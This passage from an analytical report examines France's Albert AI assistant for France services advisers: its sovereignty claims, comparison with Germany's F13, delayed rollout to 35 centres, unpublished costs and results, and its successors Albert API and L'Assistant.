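The Court of Auditors concluded that, as long as Europe lacks rivals to the big American cloud companies, administrations should aim for performance that fits their needs rather than the highest available. It thought the national health-data platform, which had chosen Microsoft for its performance, would probably have had an easier time with a less capable but sovereign host. But it estimated that commercial SecNumCloud hosting, which offers more protection, costs 25 to 45% more than traditional hosting.

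By this reasoning, a small model is the right choice if it is good enough. For an adviser, that means its answers must be correct, and advisers were still finding wrong answers in the spring of 2024. The Court's principle therefore supports DINUM's approach but doesn't show that Mistral 7B was good enough. The simplest way to find out would have been to put the same public, anonymous questions to Albert and to a large commercial model. This would have complied with the senators' own rule that experiments on anonymised data can use consumer tools, and the government had already accepted an American model for the comment trial.

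The government has since moved somewhat closer to the senators' position. Schaer told the inquiry that the first criterion for choosing a tool is how well it performs the task, followed directly by sovereignty and security. The 2026 circular also tells administrations to prefer existing shared or commercial products and to develop their own only as a last resort.

### Was France first in Europe?

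Attal offered no comparison with other countries, and at least one German project was earlier. In 2023 the state government of Baden-Württemberg was already testing F13, an assistant that summarises documents and drafts text for officials. It developed F13 with Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that trained its own language models. Judged by its base model, F13 was more home-grown than a version of Albert built on Llama 2, and at least as home-grown as one built on Mistral 7B.

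Attal's sentence may be correct as worded, because Baden-Württemberg is a region and not a country, but that is a weak defence. F13 was still in trials in 2023, but so was Albert when Attal spoke. If "100 % souveraine" is taken literally, Albert does not qualify, because of its Nvidia chips. If it means that public servants adapted an open-weight model for the state's own use, Albert was not the first even in France. The tax administration had already done that with LLaMandement, which was mostly the work of two people, and tested it on the budget bill in the autumn of 2023.

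## What were the timetable and budget, and what was delivered?

The government changed the date for Albert's rollout to France services advisers several times. The December 2023 press release, *L'État s'engage pour rendre l'action publique plus simple, plus efficace* (transformation.gouv.fr), replaced October's deadline with a vaguer one, and Rambaud and Vermeillet's Senate report gave two more dates.

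| Promise | Promised date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI for France services advisers (October 2023 release) | End of 2023 | The government postponed it by 12 December |
| Albert for volunteer advisers (December 2023 release) | "The coming months" | Advisers in about 30 centres were trying it by spring 2024 |
| Albert in France services (Senate report, April 2024) | Start of 2024, then mid-2024 | The trial had reached 35 centres by the end of 2024 |

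The October date slipped by a few months, which is a short delay for a government computer project. The 45 large digital projects that DINUM monitors last 6.3 years on average and overrun by an average of 21%, or more than a year, according to its *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025). DINUM kept its December promise, which was vague.

Albert's limited scale was the bigger disappointment. The December release set no target for the number of advisers or counters, but Attal had spoken at Sceaux of putting Albert at the service of the French people, and probably few of them met an adviser who used it.

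### Thirty-five counters

At the end of 2024, Albert was running in 35 France services centres, according to DINUM. This was about 1.3% of the network, which had more than 2,750 centres by then (France services, *Dossier de presse*, 2024). Albert was in perhaps five more centres than in the spring.

DINUM's annual report lists the tool as "Albert MFS", for *maisons France services*, among eight products from the ALLiaNCE incubator, along with Aristote and LIRIAe, which Attal had also announced at Sceaux. Elsewhere in the report, DINUM credits the assistant in the 35 centres to the ANCT, the national agency that oversees the France services network, and describes it as one of several projects that use DINUM's technology. The two passages almost certainly concern the same tool. Eight months after the Prime Minister had presented it to the country as a sovereign AI, the assistant was a partner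 agency's pilot.

DINUM did not publish the number of advisers who used Albert. If each centre had two or three, the total would be between 70 and 105.

It published no results for Albert MFS either, not even a count of questions, although the title of the review covering these projects claims that every project proved its impact that year. Other products in the list have figures. Transcr'IA transcribed 5,500 hours of teaching videos, which DINUM valued at 11 million euros, or 2,000 euros an hour. Compar:IA, a site for comparing language models in French, received up to 1,000 requests a day. These figures mostly measure activity, and the valuation of the videos looks generous.

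In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the government said its approach was to run small trials with volunteers, which let it measure whether AI tools shorten delays, make processing more accurate and improve replies to users. A trial in 35 centres fits that description well, so DINUM should have had results to report. For Albert, the useful measures would have been the share of answers that were correct and the time an adviser needed to check them. Without either figure, the best public evidence about the tool's quality is still Aurélie Geffard's account of its faults in 2024.

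DINUM did publish a result for another way to help people like the widow at the counter. In 2024 it took part in trials that combined tax and social-security data to find people who seemed to be missing out on a survivor's pension or the minimum income for older people. The administration contacted them, and 35% began a claim. DINUM does not report how many would have claimed anyway, or how many claims succeeded. Still, the method needed no language model, and it could reach people who had never thought to ask an adviser.

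### Extended or stopped?

DINUM does not seem to have announced that it would extend Albert to the whole network or end the trial. The available evidence suggests that the trial gradually ended. The code for the advisers' screens last changed in about the summer of 2025, according to the index entry for etalab-ia's *franceservices-frontend*. The service may have kept running after that, because a finished tool can run for a long time without new code. But DINUM's website does not now list Albert MFS among its AI tools for public servants, which are L'Assistant, Transcripts and the AI functions of its office software.

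DINUM did not give a reason either. A change of priorities explains more than the tool's poor answers do. In her foreword to the 2024 annual report, Stéphanie Schaer wrote that generative AI had taken its first steps in the state that year with the opening of Albert API, a service that lets other administrations build their own tools. She did not mention the France services assistant. The report's calendar of the year lists hackathons on weather and food data but not Albert's arrival at the counters. Poor answers may have played a part, but advisers were reporting them early in the trial, and the team had months afterwards to improve the tool.

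This was a defensible choice for a small team. An assistant for advisers needs someone to maintain the information sheets, train staff and deal with complaints about answers on pensions or housing benefit. DINUM is a technical department and knows little about those subjects, whereas a ministry or a benefits fund knows its own rules and could build on shared software. But no single ministry is responsible for all the subjects that France services covers.

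Many public AI projects end similarly. Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues (2026), in *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*, a report by three government inspectorates, warned of a "graveyard" of prototypes that never reach general use. DINUM had identified more than 140 AI products across the state, from 0 to 74 per ministry. The inspectors found that administrations were developing them with little coordination. To help prototypes reach general use, they recommended starting from the work staff actually do and developing the tools with those staff.

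DINUM had done some of this for Albert, with its workshops and its designer at the counters, so good preparation was evidently not enough. The inspectors' summary has a section on better relations with users, the purpose for which DINUM built Albert, but the section does not mention Albert. Its examples are the Services Publics+ tool and municipal chatbots, such as one in Plaisir, west of Paris, where the share of missed calls fell from 55% to 8%.

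### What it cost

The government seems never to have published a cost for Albert itself. The nearest figures all cover other work as well:

| Amount | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| €1.2 million | Eight products of the ALLiaNCE incubator, including Albert MFS | 2024 |
| €8.7 million | All of DINUM's AI work | 2023–2025 |
| About €55 million | DINUM as a whole, with 250 staff | As given in April 2026 |

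If DINUM had split the €1.2 million equally among the eight products, Albert MFS would have received €150,000, but there is no reason to think it did. The total also excludes 2023, when the team wrote the first code and trained the first model. DINUM does not specify whether it includes the salaries of its own engineers or the computers that all eight products shared. The incubator can therefore have invested at most €1.2 million in Albert MFS in 2024, but the full cost may have been higher.

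Cunéo and colleagues report the €8.7 million figure, which averages €2.9 million a year and covers Albert API and the early work on L'Assistant as well as the France services tool. Over the same three years, the ministries committed €26.2 million to AI, and the employment agency France Travail alone committed €18.7 million, more than twice as much as DINUM. The inspectors considered French public funding for AI fragmented and low compared with spending by large companies.

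Their summary does not state whether the €8.7 million includes salaries or computing, which makes the figure hard to interpret. If an engineer costs the state €100,000 a year in pay and charges (a round assumption), €2.9 million would pay for 29 people for a year and leave nothing for machines. The four AI specialists whom the senators counted would cost €400,000 a year, and the nine engineers in Attal's speech €900,000. Albert's staff probably cost somewhere in that range while the whole team was working on it. Computing would be extra, though a model that fits on one graphics processor is cheap to run for a few dozen counters.

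DINUM's total budget, given at the April 2026 hearing at the Assemblée nationale, is a poor guide to what Albert cost, because most of DINUM's work has nothing to do with AI. It runs a messaging service, the state's online identity system and the network that connects a million public servants. The total comes to €220,000 per member of staff, which would be more than enough to pay salaries, but it is unclear from the total alone whether salaries are included.

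DINUM reported 345 posts in 2024 to bring digital skills back into the state, but these were spread across government, so they cannot be counted as Albert's staff.

The figure is probably missing partly because Albert began as the work of a few existing DINUM employees, and such work rarely has its own budget line. The state's methods did not help. Cunéo and colleagues found that the costs of AI tools are hard to estimate and often exceed forecasts. They also criticised MAREVA 2, the state's method for judging whether a digital project is worth its cost, because it ignores indirect costs, the cost of expansion and a tool's life after launch.

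Those omissions would have mattered for Albert. Expanding it from 35 counters to 2,750 would have meant serving nearly 80 times as many. The team could have reused the software, but it would have needed more processors, more support staff and training for thousands of advisers. Much of that spending would have recurred every year. DINUM published no estimate of these costs or of the time Albert saved, and anyone deciding whether to extend it needed both.

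### What became of the name

Albert API is the direct technical continuation of Albert. It grew out of the programming interface that the team had built around its first models, and the France services screens sent their questions through it. Administrations that want AI in their own software send requests to this single access point and choose an open-weight or proprietary model. They can also use RAG on their own documents. Requests follow the same format as OpenAI's, so developers can connect tools written for that company's models with few changes. The OECD's *Albert API* (2026) gives its purpose as avoiding duplication, cutting costs and speeding up useful services. According to DINUM's *Albert API*, more than 70 public projects have used it, and it handles over 100,000 requests a week. That is far more use than the France services trial can have produced, although a request may come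 from a program rather than a person. DINUM was still finalising the version with security approval for the state's internal data.

Albert Conversation, a chat window for public servants, also kept the name, but DINUM no longer develops it, though its archived code can still be read. L'Assistant has taken over its role. L'Informaticien's *L'État va investir 655 M€ dans l'IA pour la fonction publique* reports that DINUM built L'Assistant with Mistral on Outscale's servers. It summarises, analyses and drafts documents, a much broader job than Albert's at the counter. DINUM's description of Albert API does not indicate whether L'Assistant runs on it, so for now it is safer to regard L'Assistant as Albert's successor in policy than as a later version of the same software.

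The government opened L'Assistant to about a million state employees on 16 June 2026, according to Boursorama's *Fonction publique* (2026). DITP's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026) dates the preceding trial, with 10,000 licences, from December 2025 to June 2026, while L'Informaticien reports that it lasted ten months. L'Informaticien also reports the government's finding that staff saved up to 16% of their time on document summaries. The launch coincided with a plan to spend another €655 million on AI. Reuters' *France to invest €655 million in AI* (2026) lists the money and the chatbot as separate measures, and Xinhua's *La France va doter ses agents publics d'un outil d'IA "souverain" (PM)* (2026) specifies that the funds, from the France 2030 investment programme, are for infrastructure, computing power, research, companies and industry, although L'Informaticien's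 headline assigns all of the money to the civil service. L'Assistant's own cost is therefore as unclear as Albert's. The launch may also have left out many of the France services advisers for whom DINUM first built Albert, since they work for local councils and other bodies outside the state.
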